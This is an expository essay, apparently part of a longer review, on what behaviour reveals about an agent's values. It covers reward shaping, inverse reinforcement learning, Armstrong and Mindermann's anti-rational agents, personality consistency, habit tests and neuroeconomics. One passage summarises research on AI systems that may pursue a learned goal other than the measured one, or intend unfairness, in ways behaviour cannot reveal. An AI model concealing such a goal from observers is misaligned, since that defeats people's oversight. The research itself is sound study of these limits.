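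$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

From a given start, every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount. This calculation applies to tasks that go on indefinitely. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting the potential of every final state to zero is enough to preserve this result.

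Suppose the walker's home has a potential of 0, the river path has a potential of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going out to the river then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and coming home earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The −10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9 and the round trip adds nothing. An observer could suppose that she simply enjoys the walk, or that she also loves getting to the river and hates going home. Both explanations imply the same walks. If her feelings follow the rewards, her expression as she arrives home would be better evidence of which is right than a record of her walks.

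### Agents that choose badly

So far the observer has assumed that the agent chooses well, but people don't always do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ fits her observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

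For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward. One example is an anti-rational agent, which does as badly as possible by its own standards. To construct it, define the planner $-p$ as the one that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi.$$

A rational agent with reward $R$ and an anti-rational agent with reward $-R$ behave identically in every situation. The walker might want good health and be fairly good at pursuing it, or she might want to ruin her health and be equally bad at doing so. The table includes two other explanations of her behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

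| Explanation | What is rewarding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Good health | She usually takes the option that serves her goal, with some lapses |
| Reversed | Bad health | She usually takes the option that defeats her goal, with the same lapses |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| Greedy | Doing whatever she in fact does in each situation | She always takes the most rewarding act available |

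Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. On this measure, the common scientific preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits doesn't favour the ordinary explanation, even though it looks simpler than the others. A program can compute her policy from the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour and then, with a few more lines, build the greedy or the indifferent explanation from that policy. Both are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. The reversed explanation is about as complex as the ordinary one because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

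Watching her in more environments wouldn't help either, since a full policy already specifies what she would do in every situation. Her statement that she values her health is also part of the policy. On the reversed explanation, she says it because saying it is bad for her actual goals. Dennett's proposal to attribute whatever preferences best predict behaviour has the same difficulty, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour.

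### Testing the argument

The theorem about reversed rewards is correct, but the claim about simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation is one character long and all the others are enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also count two explanations as similarly complex if their lengths differ by at most a small constant. Small differences can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation three bits shorter is eight times as likely. But the ordinary explanation is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, since removing two minus signs is as easy as adding them.

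Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, without proving it, that any sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation must specify how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't determine what each person would have paid without the bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

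This part of the argument seems weaker. If a sensible explanation requires 20 yes-or-no judgments about what counts as a mistake, any one set of answers has about a millionth of the probability of a degenerate explanation. But there are about a million sets, and if most are tolerable, their combined probability is about the same as the degenerate explanation's. Most might also lead to the same conclusion on large matters, such as whether the walker wants to be healthy. However, the combined probability of the reversed explanations increases in the same way, so the observer still can't tell whether she wants good health or bad.

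An extra assumption would break the tie, even one as modest as the claim that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims normative assumptions and think people must share some of them, because we routinely agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The assumption has to allow for systematic mistakes, not just random ones. Many methods treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they make random errors but choose better options more often. If a man buys crisps every evening, such a method would lead us to conclude that he wants them, even if he regrets it every night.

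A theory of valuing can also supply the assumption, but only if the observer already accepts that theory. If the walker has the dispositions characteristic of valuing health, the reversed explanation is false by definition on the surface account. The layer account also excludes it, because a representation of health as bad wouldn't normally cause those dispositions.

Finding the mechanism in her brain wouldn't show what she values without a similar assumption. Suppose a scan located a signal that gives each option a number, and she always took the option with the highest number. We could still call the numbers penalties and say that she chooses the worst option. Schroeder's theory of desire would rule this out if the signal also played the role in learning that he requires of a reward. But then the scan would settle the question only for people who accept his theory or a similar one.

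### What different conditions can settle

If we assume that an agent chooses well, we can learn a lot about what it values by changing its circumstances. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can arrange the environment in any way and always sees the agent's full policy. They assume the agent's reward depends only on the state it is in. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates each round, until she knows the best and worst states. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble with known odds between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best one, that state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). This also separates the agent's beliefs from its values, because the experimenter fixes the odds.

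The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 would be enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to narrow down all the gambles at once. But no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent could happen to behave like any other.

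Real experimenters have much less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only move the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. Choosing several mazes in turn, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, reduced the error.

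Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments are often enough if the agent is noisily rational in a known way. In their model, the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is its long-run value and $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. The frequency of lapses then indicates how strong a preference is. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the walker goes out on nine days out of ten, going out is worth about 2.2 more to her than staying in ($\ln 9 \approx 2.2$). If $\lambda$ is 2, the same behaviour implies a difference of about 4.4. The model assumes that the observer knows $\lambda$.

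In a single environment, a full policy still leaves many rewards possible. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ giving a long-run value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both $v$ and the observed policy $\pi$:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The policy has only 20 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves ten degrees of freedom in the rewards undetermined. The observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from the immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

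A second policy can separate these if it comes from the same reward function under a different discount factor or with different consequences for the actions. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the two conditions differ enough, either no reward function explains both policies or the reward function is known up to a constant. If no reward function explains both, one of the observer's assumptions is false. In practice, if the conditions barely differ enough, small errors in measuring the behaviour would lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

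For example, suppose a flood turns the walker back at the gate. If her potential-shaped reward gives her 9 just for setting out, she should keep trying, because she never gets the −10 for coming home. If she only enjoys the walk by the river, she should stop. But if the extra 9 depends on reaching the river, the flood removes it and both explanations predict that she will stop. Cao and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Changing the discount factor would still distinguish the two explanations. At 0.5, the extra rewards for the round trip would add up to 9 − 5 = 4, which would make her keener to go. This is easier to do with an artificial agent, because it is hard to change how much a person cares about the future without changing anything else about her.

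Both positive results assume that we know how the agent chooses. The anti-rational agent with reward $-R$ would behave like the rational agent with reward $R$ in every maze and at every discount factor, so neither method could tell them apart.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Sometimes an observer only needs to predict what an agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far this is possible for an AI system that acts on a world model that nobody can inspect. They assume that the system maximises expected utility, that observers can measure this utility, and that the system is grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the conditions where observers have seen it act.

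The paper's example is a system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In its training population, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1 and the rest are at level 0. Doctors are considering using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. In the training data, all the patients at level 1 do well under treatment 1, but only half of them (20% of the population) do well under treatment 0, so this group gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if a drug moved them to level 1, and their responses could raise or lower the advantage by up to 0.6. The system might therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so observers can't rule out either choice.

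Prediction is easier when the new conditions were common in training. If 90% of the training population had been at level 1 and that group had given treatment 1 the same advantage of 0.2, the unseen patients could have changed it by only 0.1 either way. That would have left an advantage of at least 0.1, so the system would certainly have chosen treatment 1. Evidence from several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't exclude any decision if the system knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how.

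Weaker assumptions give wider ranges. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's beliefs about the training population to be slightly wrong, the range of its possible advantage for treatment 1 widened from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. They also considered a system that has learned to pursue a goal other than the measured outcome. If that goal is met at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If observers know nothing about how the goal relates to the measured outcome, they can infer nothing from the system's behaviour about what it will choose.

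Some of the system's beliefs stay hidden even when observers know its goal. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the system expects that its utility for a person would be the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. They prove that behaviour can never show that a system intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it is close to being fair. Behaviour can, however, put limits on how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause. They also show that some knowledge of the causal structure behind the outcomes would narrow their predictions. They take their results as a reason to study the world models of AI systems directly.

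## Behaviour observed over time and in controlled tests

Even an observer who knew what an agent would do in every situation would face the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Psychologists usually see only a few acts from each person, and since the 1920s they have argued about how well one act predicts the next.

### How consistent people are

*Studies in deceit* (Hartshorne and May, 1928) describes tests in which thousands of American schoolchildren had a chance to cheat, lie or steal at little apparent risk. In some tests, the children marked their own work using an answer key, after the researchers had secretly copied what each child had written. In others, they could pocket coins that came with a puzzle or exaggerate their results in an athletic contest. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two of these situations was only about 0.2. If half of the children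 cheat in each situation, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who cheat in the first also cheat in the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest in the first.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that correlations between a personality score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, seldom exceeded 0.30. He later wrote that researchers had looked for personality in the wrong places because they assumed that people would keep the same ranking in every situation. For example, they expected the most conscientious child in one situation to be the most conscientious in the next.

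*The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from David Funder's personality textbook, replies that a correlation of 0.40 isn't small, because it means predicting correctly about 70% of the time where chance would give 50%. Funder and Daniel Ozer also re-examined classic experiments on the power of situations and found effects of about the same size. For example, the number of bystanders correlated at −0.38 with whether people helped someone in distress. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments at 0.21.

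This is a good reply to the claim that situations matter and people don't. It is less useful for inferring a value, because we can't tell from a correlation between two acts what they have in common. Funder also points out that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone talks, tends to be consistent across situations, while goal-directed behaviour depends more on the situation. Values show largely in goal-directed behaviour, so we should expect the acts that express them to vary. The walker would swim if her doctor advised it, and someone who recorded only walks would then think she had become less consistent.

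How a person's behaviour varies between situations can be evidence of what they care about. Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright watched children at a summer camp for more than 150 hours each. The children differed in which situations made them aggressive, and these patterns were fairly stable. One child might lash out when other children teased him but take an adult's warning calmly, while another did the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average but were probably upset by different things. Similarly, a child who cheats only when his parents will see the mark probably cares about something different from a child who cheats at everything.

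By the 1980s many psychologists had abandoned Mischel's side of the debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*. Some philosophers then adopted his position. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris suggested that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but lack the broad ones we usually attribute to them.

### Adding occasions together

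In 1979, Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that psychologists had been comparing single acts, which depend on many chance factors. His participants recorded their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's records usually predicted another's poorly, with correlations often below 0.3. When he compared averages over about two weeks, many correlations rose to about 0.8. He found similar results with other people's ratings and objective records of behaviour.

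The Spearman–Brown formula gives the improvement to expect. Suppose each act reflects a steady tendency plus influences that change from one occasion to the next. If two single acts correlate at $r$, the tendency accounts for a share $r$ of the differences between people on one occasion, and the passing influences account for the other $1-r$. Averaging over $n$ occasions leaves the tendency unchanged but divides the variance from the passing influences by $n$. The tendency's share of the differences in the average is therefore

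$$r_n=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/n}=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This share is the reliability of the average, and also the correlation we should expect with another average over the same number of similar occasions. With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.2, ten occasions give $2/2.8$, or about 0.71, and thirty give $6/6.8$, or about 0.88. A total has the same reliability as an average. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between the average and one further act would be $r\sqrt{n}/\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}$.

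| Occasions in the record | Reliability of the total | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

So Mischel and Epstein could both be right. Even a perfect record of a person's past would predict her next act with a correlation of only 0.45, not far above the limit Mischel reported. The same record would predict her average behaviour over the next month much better. Someone who wants to know what a person values is usually more interested in the average.

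The formula assumes that every new occasion is as informative as the others, and Mischel and Philip Peake objected to this assumption in 1982. They studied conscientiousness in college students through many kinds of behaviour, such as handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room. Averaging repeated observations gave a more stable measure of each kind of behaviour, but the correlation between different kinds still averaged only 0.13.

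Suppose, using invented numbers, that two observations of the same behaviour correlate at 0.5 and observations of two different behaviours correlate at 0.1. If researchers average ten observations of punctuality and ten of tidiness, the two averages correlate at only about 0.18, and more observations of the same two behaviours could not raise that above 0.2. But if they observe ten different behaviours once each, the total has a reliability of 0.53, which rises to 0.77 with thirty behaviours. By this reasoning, two hundred lunchtime walks are weaker evidence that the walker values her health than far fewer observations that also cover what she eats, whether she sees her doctor and how she chooses between jobs.

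### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging a person's behaviour over many occasions removes only the influences that change from one occasion to the next. If habit, constraint or pretence affects the behaviour in the same way each time, its effect remains in the average, and a longer record only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

Suppose half of the stable variation in children's honesty comes from how much they care about honesty, and half from how closely adults watch them. If the two are unrelated, a long enough record would be an almost perfectly reliable measure of how honestly each child behaves, but it would correlate with caring at only about 0.71 (the square root of one half). Observers who were confident about which children behave honestly would therefore often be wrong about which ones care about honesty. Hartshorne and May reduced this problem by making the children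 think nobody could catch them. Pretence is hard to detect in a long record for the same reason, unless the record includes times when the person believes nobody is watching.

Circumstances can make a person look more stable than she is. People go to the same office and see the same colleagues, so their behaviour may repeat because their situations do. To tell whether the stability comes from the person or her situation, researchers would have to put many people through the same set of situations, or watch what happens when someone's circumstances change.

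A more serious problem arises when the value itself changes partway through. Suppose the walker goes out six days a week for ten weeks and then once a week for another ten. Her average is 3.5 walks a week, which describes neither period. Comparing odd weeks with even weeks, a common reliability check, would miss the change because each set contains five weeks of each kind and so has the same average. Comparing the first ten weeks with the last ten would reveal it. Abby would misread Barak's record in the same way if she averaged his good years with his bad ones.

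Values change over long periods. The psychologist Lowell Kelly questioned engaged couples in the 1930s and again twenty years later. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reviews his results and concludes that values, at least, are not perfectly stable. Errors in the questionnaire affect both the twenty-year correlations and those for people who took the same questionnaire a year apart, so comparing the two helps to separate real change from error.

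All these correlations describe groups and can mislead us about any one member, so an observer who wants to know about one child needs that child's own record. For example, a correlation of 0.40 between children's shyness in one year and the next could mean that most of them hardly changed while a few changed a lot, or that they all changed moderately.

### Values on paper and values in conduct

A questionnaire can cover many values in a few minutes, but people may not live by their answers. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) describes three studies of how closely people's behaviour matches the values they report. Participants said how important they considered each of ten values, and both they and others who knew them said how often they behaved in ways that express it.

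Some values matched behaviour more closely than others. Stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement) and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expresses them. Hedonism, power, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence (concern for those close to oneself) were only marginally related. For example, people who rated benevolence as very important were not much more likely than others to act benevolently.

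Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. Most people help their friends because their friends expect it, whether or not they care much about being helpful. Suppose 95% of people who value benevolence highly, and 90% of other people, would help a friend move house. Seeing someone help would then multiply the odds that she values benevolence highly by only 1.06, while seeing her refuse would halve them. By contrast, if 10% of people who value excitement and 1% of other people take up parachuting, seeing someone do so would multiply the odds that she values excitement by ten. This suggests looking for behaviour that nobody expects of the person, or that requires her to give something up.

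Who reports the behaviour also matters. Someone who likes to think of herself as kind may exaggerate both how much she values kindness and how often she acts kindly, which would make her values and behaviour seem to match more closely than they do. Reports from other people avoid this bias. Acquaintances can judge values fairly well, at least in broad terms. Kibeom Lee and colleagues found in 2009 that people agreed with those who knew them about the two main dimensions of their values roughly as well as about their personality traits, though they agreed less about the ten separate values.

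Personality questionnaires also predict behaviour better when it is averaged over many occasions, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.56. These correlations are for traits such as extraversion, and questionnaires about values may not do equally well. Still, they suggest that a weak correlation between people's stated values and a single action is poor evidence that they are insincere.

### Making an outcome unwanted

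We can't use records of ordinary life to separate causes that always occur together, but experimenters can change one cause and hold the others fixed. The usual laboratory test for habit, outcome devaluation, works this way. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it with rats in 1981.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received a second kind free, whatever they did.
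2. The experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, so that they came to dislike it. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind.
3. The rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any pellets.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike pellets they had received for free. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The first group also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, because pressing then produced nothing. These rats must have remembered which food the lever had produced and taken into account that they no longer wanted it.

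A year later, Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they no longer wanted the food, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The extra training seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Applied to the walker, this would mean that the longer she has kept up her routine, the less it reveals about what she wants now. But researchers have had trouble producing the same effect in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts, none of which found that more training made people less sensitive to a change in what the outcome was worth. They used variants of four published tasks. In some, people worked for rewards, and in others they worked to avoid something unpleasant. Two of the attempts were replications of the only published study in which longer training had made people more habitual.

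Four laboratories then ran a larger test together, with a plan registered in advance. Eva Pool and colleagues published the results in 2022 and again found no overall effect of training. In a further analysis, people who reported little stress seemed to become more habitual with practice, while people who reported a lot of stress seemed habitual from the start. This analysis was not part of the plan, so the finding needs a separate test.

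One explanation is that people do form habits in the laboratory but can override them when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having people practise for several days pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then swapping some of the keys. When people had to respond within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old key. With a little more time, they pressed the right one. An ordinary devaluation test gives people plenty of time, so it could miss such a habit.

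The failures therefore show that it is risky to infer a habit from repetition, not that people lack habits. Even after several days of repetition in a laboratory, an action may still depend on its goal.

Passing a devaluation test shows that a person acts for the sake of some outcome, but she may want that outcome only as a means to something else. Calling off the bet would distinguish Peta from Peter, but it wouldn't show which of Peter's two reasons matters to him. Convincing Peter that the sandwiches contained no vitamins would then show whether the taste was enough for him. Each further test removes one possible reason and leaves the others in place. In practice the number of tests is limited, because people notice what the experimenter is doing and some reasons are hard to remove.

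Failing the test doesn't show that a person lacks the value either. Bernacer, Lombo and Murillo (2015), in *Habits*, give the example of a pianist whose practised finger movements help her improvise. If she moved to a keyboard with a different layout, her fingers might go to the wrong keys for weeks, even though she cared about the music as much as before.

### How long a choice takes

How long people take to choose is also evidence about what they value. People usually decide faster when they like one option much better than the other. In 2021 Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved that decision times can reveal preferences that the choices alone leave uncertain.

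The uncertainty arises because people don't always choose the same thing. Suppose the walker goes out on 60 of 100 similar days and stays in on the other 40. Staying in could still be better for her on average, even though she walks more often. If walking was better by 1 unit on each of the 60 days and staying in was better by 4 units on each of the 40, then staying in was better by an average of 1 unit per day, since $(60\times1-40\times4)/100=-1$. Economists usually exclude this possibility by assuming that the random part of her choices has a symmetric distribution or some other convenient shape, but her choices don't justify that assumption.

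Response times can replace that assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that people choose faster when the options differ more in value on a given occasion. In the example, she would decide quickly on the days she stays in and slowly on the days she walks, so an observer would have reason to doubt that she prefers walking.

Their test compares how many choices of each kind a person has made by each moment. Let $p_x$ be the probability that she chooses $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ be the share of those choices that take no longer than $t$. Define $p_y$ and $F_y(t)$ in the same way for $y$. She prefers $x$ on average, or is at worst indifferent, if

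$$p_xF_x(t)\ge p_yF_y(t)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

If 30 of her 40 quickest decisions are to walk and 10 are to stay in, and walking stays ahead in the running total as slower decisions are added, she prefers walking, however the random part of her choices is distributed. If most of her quick decisions are to stay in, the test is inconclusive, even if she walks more often overall.

To see why this works, let $D$ be how much better $x$ seems than $y$ on one occasion. She chooses $x$ when $D$ is positive and $y$ when it is negative. Since larger differences lead to faster choices, the choices of $x$ made by time $t$ are those in which $D$ is at least some amount $z$, and the choices of $y$ made by then are those in which $D$ is at most $-z$. The average of $D$ can be written as

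$$E[D]=\int_0^\infty\left[P(D\ge z)-P(D\le -z)\right]dz.$$

If choices of $x$ are never behind, the bracket is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. The average is positive if choices of $x$ are ahead over some range of times.

The weak point is the assumption that a faster choice reflects a stronger preference. Hardwick's participants were quickest to press the key they had practised, even when it was wrong. If the walker gets up from lunch without hesitating, she may want to walk very much, or she may have done it so often that she no longer decides. Response times also vary with tiredness and with how hard the options are to compare, and brain damage can slow a patient's choices for reasons unrelated to preference. Experimenters could reduce the effect of habit by using choices the person has never faced before.

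Even with new choices, the method measures only which option a person prefers on average during the experiment, which may differ from what she values. It also relies on a model in which people choose whatever seems better at the moment, so it can't detect Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, which could choose just as quickly.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Controlled tests may also fail to predict behaviour where more is at stake. In *Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad*, a retrospective on his research, Epstein (2002) describes his studies of novice parachutists. Two weeks before a jump, they rated their wish to jump above their wish to avoid it. Shortly before the jump, they rated the wish to avoid it higher, but most of them jumped anyway. Epstein says they did so because of a commitment they had made to themselves, not because they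 felt like it.

The novices' repeated ratings, taken together with their jumps, are useful evidence for the distinction between valuing and wanting because they show that the novices acted against their strongest feeling. A single rating just before the jump would have measured mainly fear, and a count of jumps would have missed the conflict. The ratings and jumps do not show whether the novices were committed to parachuting, to courage or to not backing down in front of the others.

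Epstein then tried to study the same process in the laboratory, replacing the jump with the threat of an electric shock, but the effects he had regularly found among parachutists did not appear. He concluded that behaviour depends so much on the situation that laboratory results may not generalise, because minor features of the setting can have a large influence when participants have little at stake. A meta-analysis of 565 experiments on dishonesty, with 44,050 choices in all, found more of it in laboratory studies than in field studies, so an observer who relied on the laboratory would underestimate how honest people are elsewhere.

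The best behavioural evidence combines tests with records. A devaluation test can show what a routine depends on, and a record of several kinds of behaviour can show whether the same concern appears elsewhere in the person's life. Three independent pieces of such evidence would move the odds that a walker cares about her health from even to 27 to 1, or about 96%, if each were three times as likely on that explanation as on its rival. A brain signal that was twice as likely on the health explanation would then raise the probability only to about 98%, whereas with no behavioural evidence it would raise it from 50% to 67%.

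For an ordinary case like hers, better behavioural tests would probably remove most of the need for a scan. They are also cheaper, and her partner could do some of them without equipment. The case for brain data is stronger when the tests are impossible or unreliable. Nobody can make Barak's partnership worthless to him to see whether he still tries to please Abby, and a person who knows she is being tested can pretend to hold a value. Researchers also can't run these tests on someone who is too ill to act.

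## Arguments over whether brain evidence is relevant

Even in cases like Barak's, some economists and philosophers think that brain data are irrelevant in principle, however good the scanners become.

### Theories about choice alone

The best-known argument for ignoring the brain comes from the economic theorists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they accept that psychology can inspire economic models and that experiments on behaviour can challenge them. But they object to using neuroscience directly to reject a model.

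Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish three claims in this position. The first is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second is that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity. If the second claim is true and two explanations of the walker's routine imply the same choices in all circumstances, it makes no sense to ask which is correct.

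Bernheim (2009), in *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making*, shares some of these doubts and states them more exactly. Let $x$ be the circumstances that economists usually observe, such as income and taxes, let $\omega$ be everything they don't observe, and let $y$ be the choice. Neural activity $z$ depends on the circumstances, and the choice depends on all of these:

$$z=Z(x,\omega),\qquad y=Y(z,x,\omega)$$

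Neuroscientists want to know the functions $Z$ and $Y$. Economists want to know how the distribution of $y$ changes with $x$, and they treat $\omega$ as noise. If two competing accounts of the brain process imply the same choices for every $x$, an economist loses nothing by ignoring the difference. If they imply different choices for some $x$, she can test them by observing what people choose there, without a brain scan.

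This works for someone who can observe every relevant choice and who cares only about choices. Bernheim points out that the data economists need are sometimes unavailable and rarely come from ideal conditions, so new kinds of data might help. He also notes that economists usually treat the causes of one person's action at a particular moment as noise, while psychologists often want to explain them. What the walker values is a question about one person and her reasons. So even if economists can set tax policy without knowing anything about neurons, brain evidence may still be relevant to her case.

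Other critics think Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe economics. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some of the variables involved in processing a decision but not others.

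### Theories that fit the same choices

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer argues that excluding brain data by definition just draws a boundary around economics, and he sees no point in debating a definition. He takes more seriously the claim that economists can already describe surprising behaviour in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. For example, one study found that restaurant customers who drank alcohol left tips about two percentage points higher. An economist can call alcohol and tipping complements, meaning that people want more of one when they have more of the other. This describes the choices correctly but doesn't show whether alcohol makes people more generous or just worse at arithmetic.

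His main argument for brain data is that they can help researchers choose between theories that fit the same choices. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. They can't consistently believe that red and black each have a less than even chance of being drawn from the second urn, so their beliefs about the odds don't explain the preference. Economists have produced about a dozen theories that explain it.

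More experiments on choice could separate these theories. Economists could also work out what each theory predicts about things like asset prices and test those predictions. Both take a lot of work, and Camerer expects neural tests to reduce that work by showing which theories are plausible accounts of the brain. He would combine several methods, including scans, lesion studies and experiments that briefly disrupt a brain region, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

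Bernheim doubts that rigorous tests of this kind will be easy to devise, because economic theories mostly concern patterns of choice and so have few implications about neurons. One theory might be that people choose as if the second urn held the worst mix for their bet. If neuroscientists found no sign that people imagine a worst mix, the theorist could reply that the theory only says people choose as if they did. Camerer's argument therefore needs theories about what actually happens when people choose. Claims about values are usually about what actually happens. For example, the claim that concern for her health keeps the walker going is about a cause, so evidence about causes can count against it.

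Bernheim does expect some benefits even for ordinary economics. Suppose patient people save more and are also more likely to join a pension scheme. An economist who can't measure patience might credit the scheme with savings that its members would have made anyway, and a biological measure of patience would help correct this mistake. Findings about the brain might also suggest which variables to put in a model, though economists could then use the model without referring to those findings. In a longer paper, *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008), Bernheim concludes that the field's potential contributions are real but often overstated.

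An early comment on the dispute, from the economics site Econlib (2006), gives an example closer to values. The question is whether people value money directly or only for what it buys. Brain scans could help by letting researchers compare people's reactions to money with their reactions to immediate consumption. But similar reactions would not be enough to show that people value money for its own sake, because a brain that learned by something like Q-learning might respond strongly to money even if it were only a means. Scanning people as they received money they knew they could never spend would be more informative.

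### Preferences as real mental states

Dietrich and List reject both the claim that economics should do without minds and the idea that brain processes should replace preferences and beliefs in economic explanations. They argue against restricting economics to choices by pointing out that sciences acquire new kinds of evidence as instruments improve. They add that a theory can be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots and pans to develop theories about how people lived.

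Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home. When his host offers him a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices, because he chooses medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company, and any of these could produce the same choices. Dietrich and List think that one explanation may still be correct, and that we could look for it by asking him, watching him in new situations, or using psychological data.

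Their positive argument is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists accept electrons. The best economic theories require states that function as preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept, at least provisionally, that people have such states. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle which preferences a person has. The theories that Armstrong and Mindermann compare all include a reward function, but some imply that the walker wants good health and others that the walker wants bad health.

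Dietrich and List argue against replacing preferences with descriptions of neural activity, because a complete physical description can be a poor explanation. When a cat comes into the kitchen as its owner prepares food, we can explain this by its desire to eat and its belief that there is food there. We can also predict that it will go to the living room if it smells food there instead. It would be hopelessly complicated to get the same prediction by revising a description of all the cat's neural activity. Dietrich and List accept that physical facts determine mental ones, but deny that the best explanation must therefore be physical. Brain data can still help to decide which preference or belief an agent has.

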